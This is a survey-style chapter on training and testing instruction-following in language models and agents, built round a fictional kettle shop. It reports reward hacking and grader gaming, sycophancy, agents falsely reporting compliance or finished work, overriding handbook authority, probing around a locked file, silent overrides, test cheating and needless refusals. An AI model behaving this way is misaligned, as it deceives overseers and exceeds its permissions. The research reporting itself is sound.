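A lab can also use an eval's prompts and grading method to train a model, by rewarding the replies that pass. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's rankings of whole replies, which didn't record which constraint a reply had broken. By 2025, labs were grading replies on each constraint separately.

### From a complaint to a reward

Suppose a lab wants to fix the fault that puts the shop's kettles in the wrong order. It would go through these steps:

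1. Engineers collect or write thousands of prompts that contain the constraint, such as a request for product suggestions with "list them from cheapest to dearest" added.
2. The model writes several different replies to each prompt.
3. A grader gives each reply a reward, such as 1 if the prices ascend and 0 if they don't.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make the rewarded replies more probable and the others less so.
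5. The updated model answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Many labs carry out step 4 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply with the others to the same prompt. If r is a reply's reward, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 replies pass, the average score is 0.25, so each pass counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The prompts therefore have to be ones that the model in training passes only some of the time.

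### Constraints seen and unseen in training

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, also trained models with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program graded the replies. They took requests from a public training set and added up to six constraints to each, using a list of incompatible pairs to avoid contradictions. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types written for training, none of which appear in IFBench. The model generated 16 replies to each prompt, and each reply was rewarded for every constraint it met. A run took about a day on eight GPUs.

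The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types seen in training) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench (types not seen) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, word constraints only | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, sentence constraints only | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, counting constraints only | 45.3% | 53.1% |

The model improved on unseen constraints, so it had learned more than a list of familiar ones, but it still failed more than half of IFBench. Models trained on five or six constraints at once did better than models trained on fewer, even though IFEval's prompts contain at most three. IFEval scores fell the most when Pyatkin and colleagues left all length or keyword constraints out of training. Leaving out letter case or formatting constraints made little difference, so models apparently need direct training on some kinds of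 constraints but not others.

They also compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of a good and a bad reply. With the same prompts and checks, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval against DPO's 79.7%, but only 30.6% against 29.3% on IFBench. Most of GRPO's advantage was on constraints the model had already practised.

### Satisfying the checker at the expense of the task

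The same training made Tülu 3 worse at answering ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the replies, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. In one example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. An overtrained model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

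Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores the general quality of a reply. A reply that was rewarded for meeting its constraints gained an extra point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The model's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but its IFBench score was 30%, so it kept only about a quarter of its gain on unseen constraints. The training run was also shorter, which may explain part of the loss.

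Models now in commercial use can also satisfy a constraint without properly answering the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question, and three model judges gave its answer an average of 9.33 out of 10. When they added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. IFBench counts that reply as a success. Among the frontier models they tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the requests, so a high score can be a reason for developers to check the quality of a model's answers.

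Some loss of quality is unavoidable when constraints are awkward, but training can make it worse. Yoon and colleagues applied ordinary verifiable-reward training to five small-model set-ups and compared it with their own method, CALIF.

| Average of five set-ups | IFBench | Quality of answer (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Verifiable rewards alone | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.6 |

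CALIF uses the original model's own probabilities as a rough measure of whether a reply answers the request. Before training, the original model writes one reply with the constraints and one without. The software calculates each reply's per-token probability when the prompt contains only the request, and these two figures set the bottom and top of a range. During training, a reply that meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its probability is within the range. It earns only the normal reward if its probability is below the range, and nothing if it is above. A list of bold keywords is an improbable answer to a question about flower prices, so it would probably miss the bonus. Without the upper limit, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are highly predictable.

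Training on checkable constraints can also make a model worse at following other kinds of instruction. Qwen3-1.7B originally scored 18.1% on single-message prompts from AdvancedIF, a rubric test Meta built with Surge's help. Its score was 12.4% after ordinary verifiable-reward training and 19.3% with CALIF. Ordinary training made almost no difference when the model reasoned before replying. Across three rubric tests, models scored higher than their original versions on 14 of 45 measures after ordinary training and on 40 with CALIF.

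Another remedy is to have code grade what it can and a model grade the rest. *VerIF* (2025) reports 84.5% on IFEval with both graders, 76.2% without the code and 74.7% without the model. On CFBench, a broader test, removing the model lowered the score from 72% to 59%, while removing the code did not lower it. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a check that the reply serves the purpose of the request. It also adds tripwires that detect gaming but don't affect the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for learning to avoid them.

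### Rubrics and trained graders

A rubric can cover rules that a program can't check reliably. For the shop's ban on sending customers to support, the rubric might include the question "Does the reply avoid directing the customer to the support team?"

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test and a training method based on it. The test has 1,645 prompts with expert-written rubrics, which average six to ten criteria depending on the category. One rubric requires a reply about walks in the Ozarks to list five to eight of them, sort them from shortest to longest and give every time in a set format. A sample reply met six of its seven criteria but failed overall because the headings were bold without also being italic and underlined.

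Experts can't write rubrics for every training prompt, so Meta trained a copy of its Llama 4 Maverick model to write them. It trained another copy as the grader, first to imitate experts' verdicts and explanations, which brought the grader's F1 score to 0.656. Meta then trained the grader on more replies, rewarding each verdict that matched the expert's, and the score rose to the 0.728 that Surge reported. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training.

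Meta then used the rubrics and the grader to train Maverick. A reply earned a reward only if the grader passed it on every criterion. Maverick's average on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest gain, from 42.4% to 51.5%, was on following system prompts. Maverick gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge and almost nothing on IFEval, where it already scored 90%. Surge supplied both the training prompts and the AdvancedIF test prompts, so the smaller gain on MultiChallenge is probably a better guide to how much improvement other developers would notice.

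Giving partial credit for each criterion worked less well, averaging 53.6%. AdvancedIF passes a reply only if it meets every criterion, so this comparison favours an all-or-nothing reward.

In early runs, the model learned to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, and the grader accepted them as true. To prevent this, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The reply must contain no odd additions, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and its last sentence must be complete. They say this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than a count.

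Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reward hacking grows during training. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models regrade its replies. Before training, GPT-4o mini, the weaker of their two graders, agreed with the stronger models on 83% of medical criteria. But training pushes the model towards replies that the grader wrongly passes. Early in the medical run, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria the grader had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

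The graders often passed a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part. If the shop's rubric included the criterion "apologises and states the 30-day deadline", such a grader might pass a reply that only apologises. The shop should split that criterion in two.

A stronger grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubrics still preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. Most criteria rewarded a reply for containing something, and the trained model's replies became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The prompts were expert questions rather than developers' system prompts, but a shop's rubric could easily have the same bias if it listed only what a reply must include.

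Models game different kinds of graders in different ways. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the rule-gaming seen when programs do the grading with the flattery, self-praise and wordiness that earn higher scores from model graders. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes grading each training step on a random selection of the criteria, so that a stock template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, is less likely to raise the score.

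### When instructions conflict

In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a training set for conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warn in *IH-Challenge* that a failure to prioritize the higher-ranked instruction is easy to confuse with an ordinary failure to follow instructions. For example, the shop's assistant may have to list 200 products from cheapest to most expensive when a customer asks for the reverse. If the list comes back jumbled, a grader can't tell whether the model tried to do what the customer asked or just sorted badly. Training on that task might improve the model's sorting without teaching it which instruction takes priority.

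OpenAI therefore set three design rules:

- Each task must be simple, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", so that a failure almost certainly concerns priority.
- A short Python program must be able to mark the reply, because conflicts can be subjective and models can game a model grader.
- No trivial shortcut may earn a high reward on every task. A model could protect passwords by refusing every message that mentions one, so some prompts state that the password is not confidential, and refusing to give it counts as a failure.

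Each task combines a higher-ranked instruction with a lower-ranked message meant to make the model break that instruction. Another model writes these messages during training and revises them when they fail. A program checks only whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, so the check works whatever the message contains.

OpenAI used the set to train GPT-5 mini. On a private test of conflicts between developers and users, the share of replies that obeyed the developer rose from 83% to 95%. The score on conflicts between OpenAI's system messages and developers stayed at 86%. These tests often needed model graders, so training on simple tasks that a program can mark had carried over to instructions that a program can't check.

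The rule against shortcuts mattered. When OpenAI left out the harmless requests, obedience to the higher-ranked instruction rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model was worse overall. Its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Even with the full set, the trained model's win rate in chat comparisons against o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both results under the heading "No capability regressions", though Guo and colleagues call them slight regressions.

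### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter them, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible causes, so the ratings may be only part of the explanation.

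OpenAI did not catch the problem before the launch. The update did well on OpenAI's evals, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but their trial was unlikely to expose the flattery because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which had helped to cause it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

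OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. It then promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the measurements look good;
- test for flattery before each release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- offer some updates to volunteers first;
- announce even subtle changes, along with known limitations.

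In its first statement, which a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A rating records whether a user liked a reply, while a constraint check records whether the reply met one requirement. The customer with the caravan would probably give a thumbs-up to "Yes, the £24 kettle draws 900 watts" and a thumbs-down to "I don't have that information", although only the second follows the shop's rule. She hasn't seen the system prompt, so she can't rate how well the model obeyed it. Her thumbs-down also covers the whole reply, so a lab can't tell whether she disliked the sorting, the tone or what the reply told her. A constraint check avoids these problems, but it measures only its one requirement, so a list of bold keywords can pass.

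Choosing better ratings would not remove the difference between user approval and compliance with a developer's rules. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on heart emojis because they are easy to interpret, correlate with long-term satisfaction and, though sparse, are numerous enough at scale. None of these reasons concerns a developer's rules. A thumbs-down is probably more useful for finding failures than for training, because an engineer can read the conversation, identify the broken rule and write a check for it.

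### Whether reasoning helps or hurts

Labs have also trained models to reason at length before they reply, mostly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and coding. Reasoning models do very well on tests such as COLLIE, but some researchers have found that this training makes models worse at following instructions.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems with one to three checkable constraints each, such as a ban on commas. The best of 23 reasoning models met every constraint on only 51% of the problems. Fu and colleagues then trained several models to reason. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint 16.0% of the time and had an average maths score of 13.6%. Training it to imitate long reasoning lowered the first figure to 7.9% and raised the maths score to 23.1%. Reinforcement learning alone lowered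 the first figure to 10.5% and raised the maths score to 28.4%. The model started from such a low level of constraint-following that these results are weak evidence about finished commercial models.

Length seems to be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues trained another model with replies capped at about 1,000 tokens, it met every constraint 19.1% of the time, compared with 14.3% when the cap was about 8,000. But the model with the longer cap was much better at maths. They also repeated the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, just before its answer. Compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

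*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions about a model's reasoning, such as to reason only in French. Six open models followed them 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the visible reply. Training on rewritten reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance from 11% to 27%, and more training raised it to 44%, but the model's accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes training on small edits, arguing that completely rewritten examples can restrict a model to a narrow style of reasoning. The shop's website never reads the reasoning, so these failures would affect the shop mainly by raising its costs if the model ignored a limit on length.

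By contrast, more reasoning improved scores when He and colleagues ran the same models on AdvancedIF with full and with minimal reasoning. Full reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 60.9% to 68.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 58.2% to 63.8%. GPT-5 gained only 2.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro gained almost nothing.

An experiment in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. It ran IFEval on nine open models that can answer with or without reasoning. Reasoning lowered the whole-prompt scores of the five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while the four Hunyuan models gained up to 3.3 points or stayed level. Between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse, but these changes partly cancelled out in the averages.

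The effect of reasoning depended on the type of constraint. The Qwen3 models did 5.3 points better with it on constraints that require counting or coordinating the whole reply, and 8.5 points worse on those that a single stray word or punctuation mark can break. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, which could have exaggerated the pattern, but it also appeared in all four Hunyuan models with the same groups. Part of the loss came from changes in the length of the final answer. Among pairs of replies of similar length, the loss shrank to about two points.

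Failure rates also vary by model. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models translated text after receiving a rule about what a word meant, and one version of the prompt told them to ignore the rule. When told to ignore it, GPT-5.5 still applied the rule in 29% of cases without reasoning and in none with reasoning. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, applied the rule in 98.6% of all cases. Since a fifth of the prompts told it to ignore the rule, it must have wrongly applied the rule in at least nine in ten of those.

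Both 2026 studies turned reasoning on and off in finished models, so they don't test whether training a model to reason makes it worse at following instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments suggest it doesn't have to, if the reward covers constraints as well as correct answers. They trained an untuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason before replying and rewarded it for meeting constraints. It scored 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for Tülu 3, which is built on the same model but wasn't prompted to reason first. A Qwen model trained the same way scored 53.7% on IFBench but was a poor assistant, scoring 1.1% on AlpacaEval.

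## Standing instructions in agents and business work, 2026

Labs usually train models to follow constraints in a single reply, which contains everything the grader needs. An agent, a model that acts through tools, may search records, edit files and send messages in dozens of steps before it reports back. The rules in its system prompt apply to every step, so it can break a rule along the way and still produce the right result.

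Suppose the kettle shop lets its assistant issue refunds but requires it to check the courier's record before refunding a lost parcel. The assistant refunds a customer £24 without checking. The parcel was lost, so the refund is correct and the accounts show no error. But if the assistant skips the check again, it may refund a customer who is lying about a lost parcel.

### Marking the rules apart from the result

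*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that scores the two separately. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, released it in November. The test simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, with 809 tools between them. It has 396 public tasks: 100 plain requests, 97 requests with extra instructions about how to act, 100 requests that leave out something only the user knows, and 99 with both extra instructions and missing information. The team keeps another 400 tasks private so that they stay out of training data.

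Twelve models attempted each public task three times under five harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent, for a total of 71,280 attempts. One harness was a simple loop, and the other four were products that people use, such as OpenHands and OpenClaw.

Each attempt faces up to four checks:

- Code inspects the final contents of the services, such as whether exactly one message went out.
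- A model judge compares the agent's changes to the databases with those of a reference solution.
- A second judge reads the agent's closing message to the user.
- A third judge reads the whole record of tool calls and decides whether the agent obeyed each instruction.

In one task, a user wants the link to a half-remembered album sent to the group planning a friend's party. The developer's instructions require the agent to send a numbered list of two items, with the link at the very end, and then confirm to the user in one sentence without summarising what it did. GLM 5.2 found the album and sent a correct list to the correct group. It failed the task because it then told the user that it had found the album on the phone, matched it on the streaming service and sent the link.

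On the tasks with extra instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts were correct except that the model did not follow those instructions. These were about 5,100 of the 35,280 attempts at those tasks, or one in seven. A developer who checked only the outcome would have counted them as successes.

Annotators made each task by starting with one that a reference model could complete and adding instructions until the model failed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary use. The reference models were GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the test is probably biased against them, as MultiChallenge was against the models used to select its conversations.

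### Nine categories and the six classes

Yang and colleagues sort their 1,046 instruction checks into nine categories. The last column of the table below gives the closest of OpenAI's six classes for each category. The matches are loose because OpenAI's classes mostly describe replies.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and outcome constraints | Values, targets and scope of an action | Include a named person in the calendar event | Content requirements |
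| Response content and presentation | Wording and layout of messages to the user | Put the event's title on its own line | Format following, content requirements |
| Ordering and preconditions | What must happen before an action | Read the transcript before updating the spreadsheet | Ordered instructions |
| Tool-output grounding | Claims and decisions must match the evidence found | Take a limit from the written reply, not an inaccessible voice note | Overconfidence |
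| Lookup and provenance | Using an authoritative source or recording where a fact came from | Put the source draft's title in the reminder | None, or content requirements |
| Specific-tool workflows | Using or avoiding a particular tool | Read the document itself, not an export | None, or negative instructions |
| Clarification and assumptions | When to ask and when to proceed | Ask when the teams should bring their robots on stage | Overconfidence |
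| Process constraints | Redundant calls and set procedures | Don't repeat a call whose result is known | Negative instructions |
| Unsupported actions and recovery | What to do when a tool fails or can't do something | State that engagement figures are unavailable | Overconfidence |

Ranking has no category of its own. The six classes don't properly cover lookup and tool choice, because a model that only writes replies can't choose the wrong tool.

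Averaged across the models, violations were most common for response content and presentation, for clarification and assumptions, and for process constraints. But the models differed greatly. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed only 3.8% of the checks on response content, and GPT 6 Astra failed only 1.1% of those on clarification. On process constraints, even the best model, GLM 5.2, failed 10.0% of the checks, though this rate is rough because the category has just 16. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 1.8% of the ordering checks. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate in all nine categories.

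Ordering looks much easier here than in the quiz-show test, where open models lost their place among hundreds of questions. This is probably because an agent often has to read the transcript first anyway to fill in the spreadsheet.

The violation rates may be slightly too high. In an audit of 100 attempts, reviewers agreed with every verdict of the instruction judge. But a second review, of ten passes and ten failures from each category, upheld all 90 passes and overturned 11 of the 90 failures. Some of the overturned failures involved conditional rules whose condition never arose, such as the shop's 30-day rule when nobody had mentioned a return.

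### Agents that guess instead of asking

When a request lacked a detail, the prompt told agents to search the services first and, if the information was not there, to "ask the user for it instead of guessing". A language model played the user and answered direct questions. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without consulting this simulated user. This is similar to the missing-data failure, except that here the agent would have gotten the data by asking.

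In one bakery task, the user asks the agent to record a customer's extra order of bread rolls and croissants and text her a confirmation, but doesn't say how many of each. Under OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked, learned that the order was for 6 rolls and 24 croissants, and recorded both. Under the simple loop, the same model recorded one of each and texted the customer that her order was in. It also followed all five of the developer's instructions, including looking up the customer first, reading the spreadsheet back after changing it and setting an alarm to prepare the order, so a grader that checked only those instructions would have passed it.

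Agents succeeded in 4.7% of attempts when they never consulted the user, and in 50.5% when they got a reply. In 169 of the 248 successes without a question, the agent picked one of several options visible in the services and matched the user's choice by luck.

GPT 6 Astra got a reply from the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. But a reply doesn't prove that the agent asked the right question. Claude Fable 5 asked for the missing information in 22 of 30 sampled first messages. In some of the others, it guessed and reported the job as finished.

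The harness can affect whether an agent asks the user for missing information. OpenClaw's prompt includes the line "the goal is to come back with answers, not questions". On one task, GPT 5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls under OpenClaw searching for a fact that only the user knew, but under the simple loop it asked the user. Yang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of that line, and OpenClaw also presents tools differently.

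Averaged over all models and tasks, the four commercial-style harnesses scored within 0.05 points of the simple loop. The best combination overall was GPT 6 Astra with OpenHands, at 70.0%. But the same harness could have large, opposite effects on different models. When the user held the missing detail, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. A developer who changes the harness should therefore retest the system prompt, even if the model stays the same.

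### Company handbooks as instructions

MultiVerse tasks have about three instructions each. Businesses often have far more rules, and they keep them in documents that the request doesn't mention. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests models under that arrangement. The researchers work at Surge AI, the data company behind the criticism of IFEval, but in this paper they used programs to mark everything.

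The test has 65 tasks in finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics and human resources. Each task puts the agent inside a fictional company with files, email and chat, and sometimes a calendar or an issue tracker. The agent gets a short request such as "handle today's unread emails according to the handbook". The handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages, and their authorities, thresholds and deadlines differ from task to task, so a model can't rely on a version it has seen before.

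In 592 of the 824 checks, a program confirms that the agent did something required, such as filing a ticket with the right person. The other 232 confirm that it did not do something forbidden. For instance, in a task to schedule three exit interviews, the calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286.

An attempt passes only if it meets every check, and each task has about 13. Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate, at 36.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 23.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 with 21.9% and GPT-5.5 with 21.5%, all but GPT-5.5 at their highest reasoning setting. Grok 4.3 passed 0.8%. If failures were independent, Fable 5 would have met about 92% of individual checks (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34).

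Allowing one failed check per attempt raised Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%, and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%. Panavas and colleagues warn against finding the higher scores reassuring, because the missed check was often an approval or a hold rather than a presentation detail.

They read the failed attempts and describe four recurring faults, through examples rather than counts.

- A request displaced a rule. A handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was neither of them emailed an order to dismiss someone at once. GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure in the company chat. In one run, it had searched for the written authorisation, found none and gone ahead.
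- The agent made a check and then ignored the result. Any unexplained item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval, and a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500. Opus 4.8 looked up who he was, then confused him with the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.
- The agent skipped a check. A medical claim needed laboratory results less than six months old. The results were one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the claim without opening the file.
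- The final report claimed compliance anyway. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

The last of these affects how a developer should supervise an agent. A manager who reads only the summary would approve the medical claim. Panavas and colleagues call the agent's own report the least reliable part of the record, and they recommend putting hard controls in code that can block a tool call. The shop could block its refund tool until the assistant has opened the courier's record, even if the assistant reports that it has already checked.

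They also argue that more reasoning helps some models but not others, since the highest setting raised Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7. With 260 attempts per setting, chance could easily explain changes of this size, but not the large gap between Fable 5 and the other models.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers give standing instructions to coding agents in a text file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. Common tips for writing these files include keeping them under about 300 lines and putting important rules at a particular end of the file. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such advice by changing one feature of the file at a time.

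McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used a program to check 16,050 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) for compliance with a deliberately trivial rule. Under the rule, which was in an instruction file, the agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, which was described there as a requirement of an audit system. No model added the comment to any of 1,669 functions written without that instruction, so its presence showed that the agent was following the file.

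He varied four things:

- the file's length, from 25 to 500 lines;
- the rule's position, from the second line to the last;
- whether the instructions sat in one file or several;
- whether a second file contradicted the rule by banning comments inside functions.

McMillan detected no effect from length, contradiction, position or number of files. For length and contradiction, the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by between 10 and 20 to one. For position and number of files, McMillan can't rule out an effect. The experiment could reliably detect a change of 15 percentage points but had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of length, so smaller effects may exist.

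The task mattered more. Compliance differed by 26.2 points between changing an existing page layout and building a new analytics page, though the agent wrote a similar number of functions in each. Compliance also fell within a session, with each further function lowering the odds by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that started with a 90% chance of adding the comment would have about a 79% chance fifteen functions later. Much of the actual decline came in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. McMillan noticed the pattern after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

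A missing comment is also about the simplest failure an agent can make. Compliance with rules that need interpretation could well depend on position or length, even though compliance with this one did not. For rules as mechanical as `// @tracked`, running a script that rejects any function without the comment is a better option than rewriting the file.

### Correct answers that break the rules

A model can get the right result while breaking its rules even when it uses no tools. In *The Instruction Gap* (January 2026), Tripathi and colleagues counted violations in document search, one of the most common business uses of language models. The software finds relevant passages in a company's documents, and the model writes an answer from them under a system prompt like the IT helpdesk's.

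The researchers took 600 queries from their own company's internal benchmark and wrote instructions for five support roles. A model judge counted violations of scope, format, tone and procedure separately from correctness.

| Model | Violations | Violations per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 1.1 | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 700 | 1.2 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 1.2 | 86% |
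| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 756 | 1.3 | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 1.3 | 87% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 1.4 | 78% |
| GPT-5 nano | 848 | 1.4 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,061 | 1.8 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 1,094 | 1.8 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 1.9 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,202 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 2.2 | 76% |

GPT-4.1 mini was as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4 but broke the rules nearly 50% more often. o4-mini committed fewer violations than GPT-4.1 mini but also gave fewer correct answers, partly because it declined 16% of the queries, including many that Tripathi and colleagues thought it could easily have answered.

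Even the best model averaged more than one violation per answer, though some answers may have had several and others none. A missing empathetic phrase counts as much as an answer on a forbidden subject.

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which also ranked third among the thirteen models tested, all of which are now old. Tripathi and colleagues chose it because its judgments matched people's most closely in a trial, but a model may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. Claude Sonnet 4's rank is therefore less certain than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

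### The letter of an instruction and its intent

Tests that count violations treat the written rule as what the developer wanted. GPT-4.1's literal reading of instructions showed that this can be wrong, as when a customer who has already sent back her kettle is told she has 30 days to return it. Misreading an intention is more serious in agents, because they can act on the mistake.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives examples of agents that did more than the user asked. When a user asked DeepSeek how feasible a change would be, the model made the change and replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Another user asked Kimi whether there was a better way to handle some software builds. In its reasoning, the model identified this as a question, then concluded that it "might be inviting a solution".

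That guess is sometimes right, since many people who ask "can you fix this?" want it fixed. But acting by mistake usually makes more work than answering by mistake. If the agent only answers, the user has to send one more message, but if it edits several files that the user wanted left alone, someone has to find and undo the edits.

The same agents tended to look for ways around a locked file instead of treating the lock as a reason to stop. One Kimi K3 run tried six ways around the lock. The agent broke no written instruction, because nobody had written "do not edit this file", but whoever set the permission presumably didn't want the file edited.

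An instruction can also change more than the user intended. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies assistants that store a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. On 20 questions that called for a personal choice, assistants with a neutral memory told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. Assistants with a stored preference for short answers did so more often. Someone who once asked for brevity probably wanted fewer words, and never agreed to let the assistant decide. The user doesn't see the stored preference alongside the reply, so nothing there explains why the alternatives are missing.

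HANDBOOK.md includes tasks that penalise agents for following rules too literally. In the exit-interview task, the woman who wrote the handbook has emailed a change to the procedure, and the request says that her email takes precedence. The agent should follow her email, but it must not depart from the handbook for the vice-president who demands a dismissal, because he or she lacks the authority to change the rule. A developer can help by stating who has that authority, for example by naming the people whose messages may override the system prompt.

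### Silent overrides

In a silent override, a model understands the request but produces something different without saying so. Suppose the kettle shop asks a model for a product description that includes "the fastest kettle in Britain". The model has no evidence for the claim, so it writes "a fast-boiling kettle" instead. The description reads well, the shop publishes it, and the owner finds out weeks later that the slogan is missing.

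This failure is classed as a broken content requirement. But the six classes describe what the reply got wrong, and an override differs from other failures because the model changed the request and concealed the change. A developer who sees only the missing slogan can't tell whether the model dropped it by accident or on purpose.

Silent overrides are hard to count because a grader has to decide which departures matter and whether a vague remark counts as disclosure. Different decisions could change the totals a great deal.

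On one reading, an override is a plain reliability fault. The shop's software and staff use the output as if it followed the instructions, so an undetected change does more harm than an open refusal, which at least shows that the shop needs to look elsewhere. The owner may also have had a test certificate to support the slogan.

On the other reading, the model used judgement that a good employee might share, and its mistake was to keep quiet. A copywriter who doubted that the kettle was the fastest in Britain would be right to hesitate, since a false claim could mislead customers and bring a complaint. But a good copywriter would tell the owner. This reading is the more convincing one where the request would harm someone, but it is weak where the model merely prefers another style.

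A model's obedience and openness can also differ in the opposite direction. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks with conflicting tests and recorded whether they cheated and whether they disclosed the conflict. Models that cheated almost always did so by writing a special case into the code.

| Model | Cheated | Disclosed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
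| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 96.7% |

Opus 4.8 usually cheated and usually mentioned the problem. Opus 5.5 never cheated in 60 attempts and nearly always reported the conflict. These rates may not carry over to business writing, because coding agents are used to reporting failing tests, but a model may not recognize that it should report a softened slogan.

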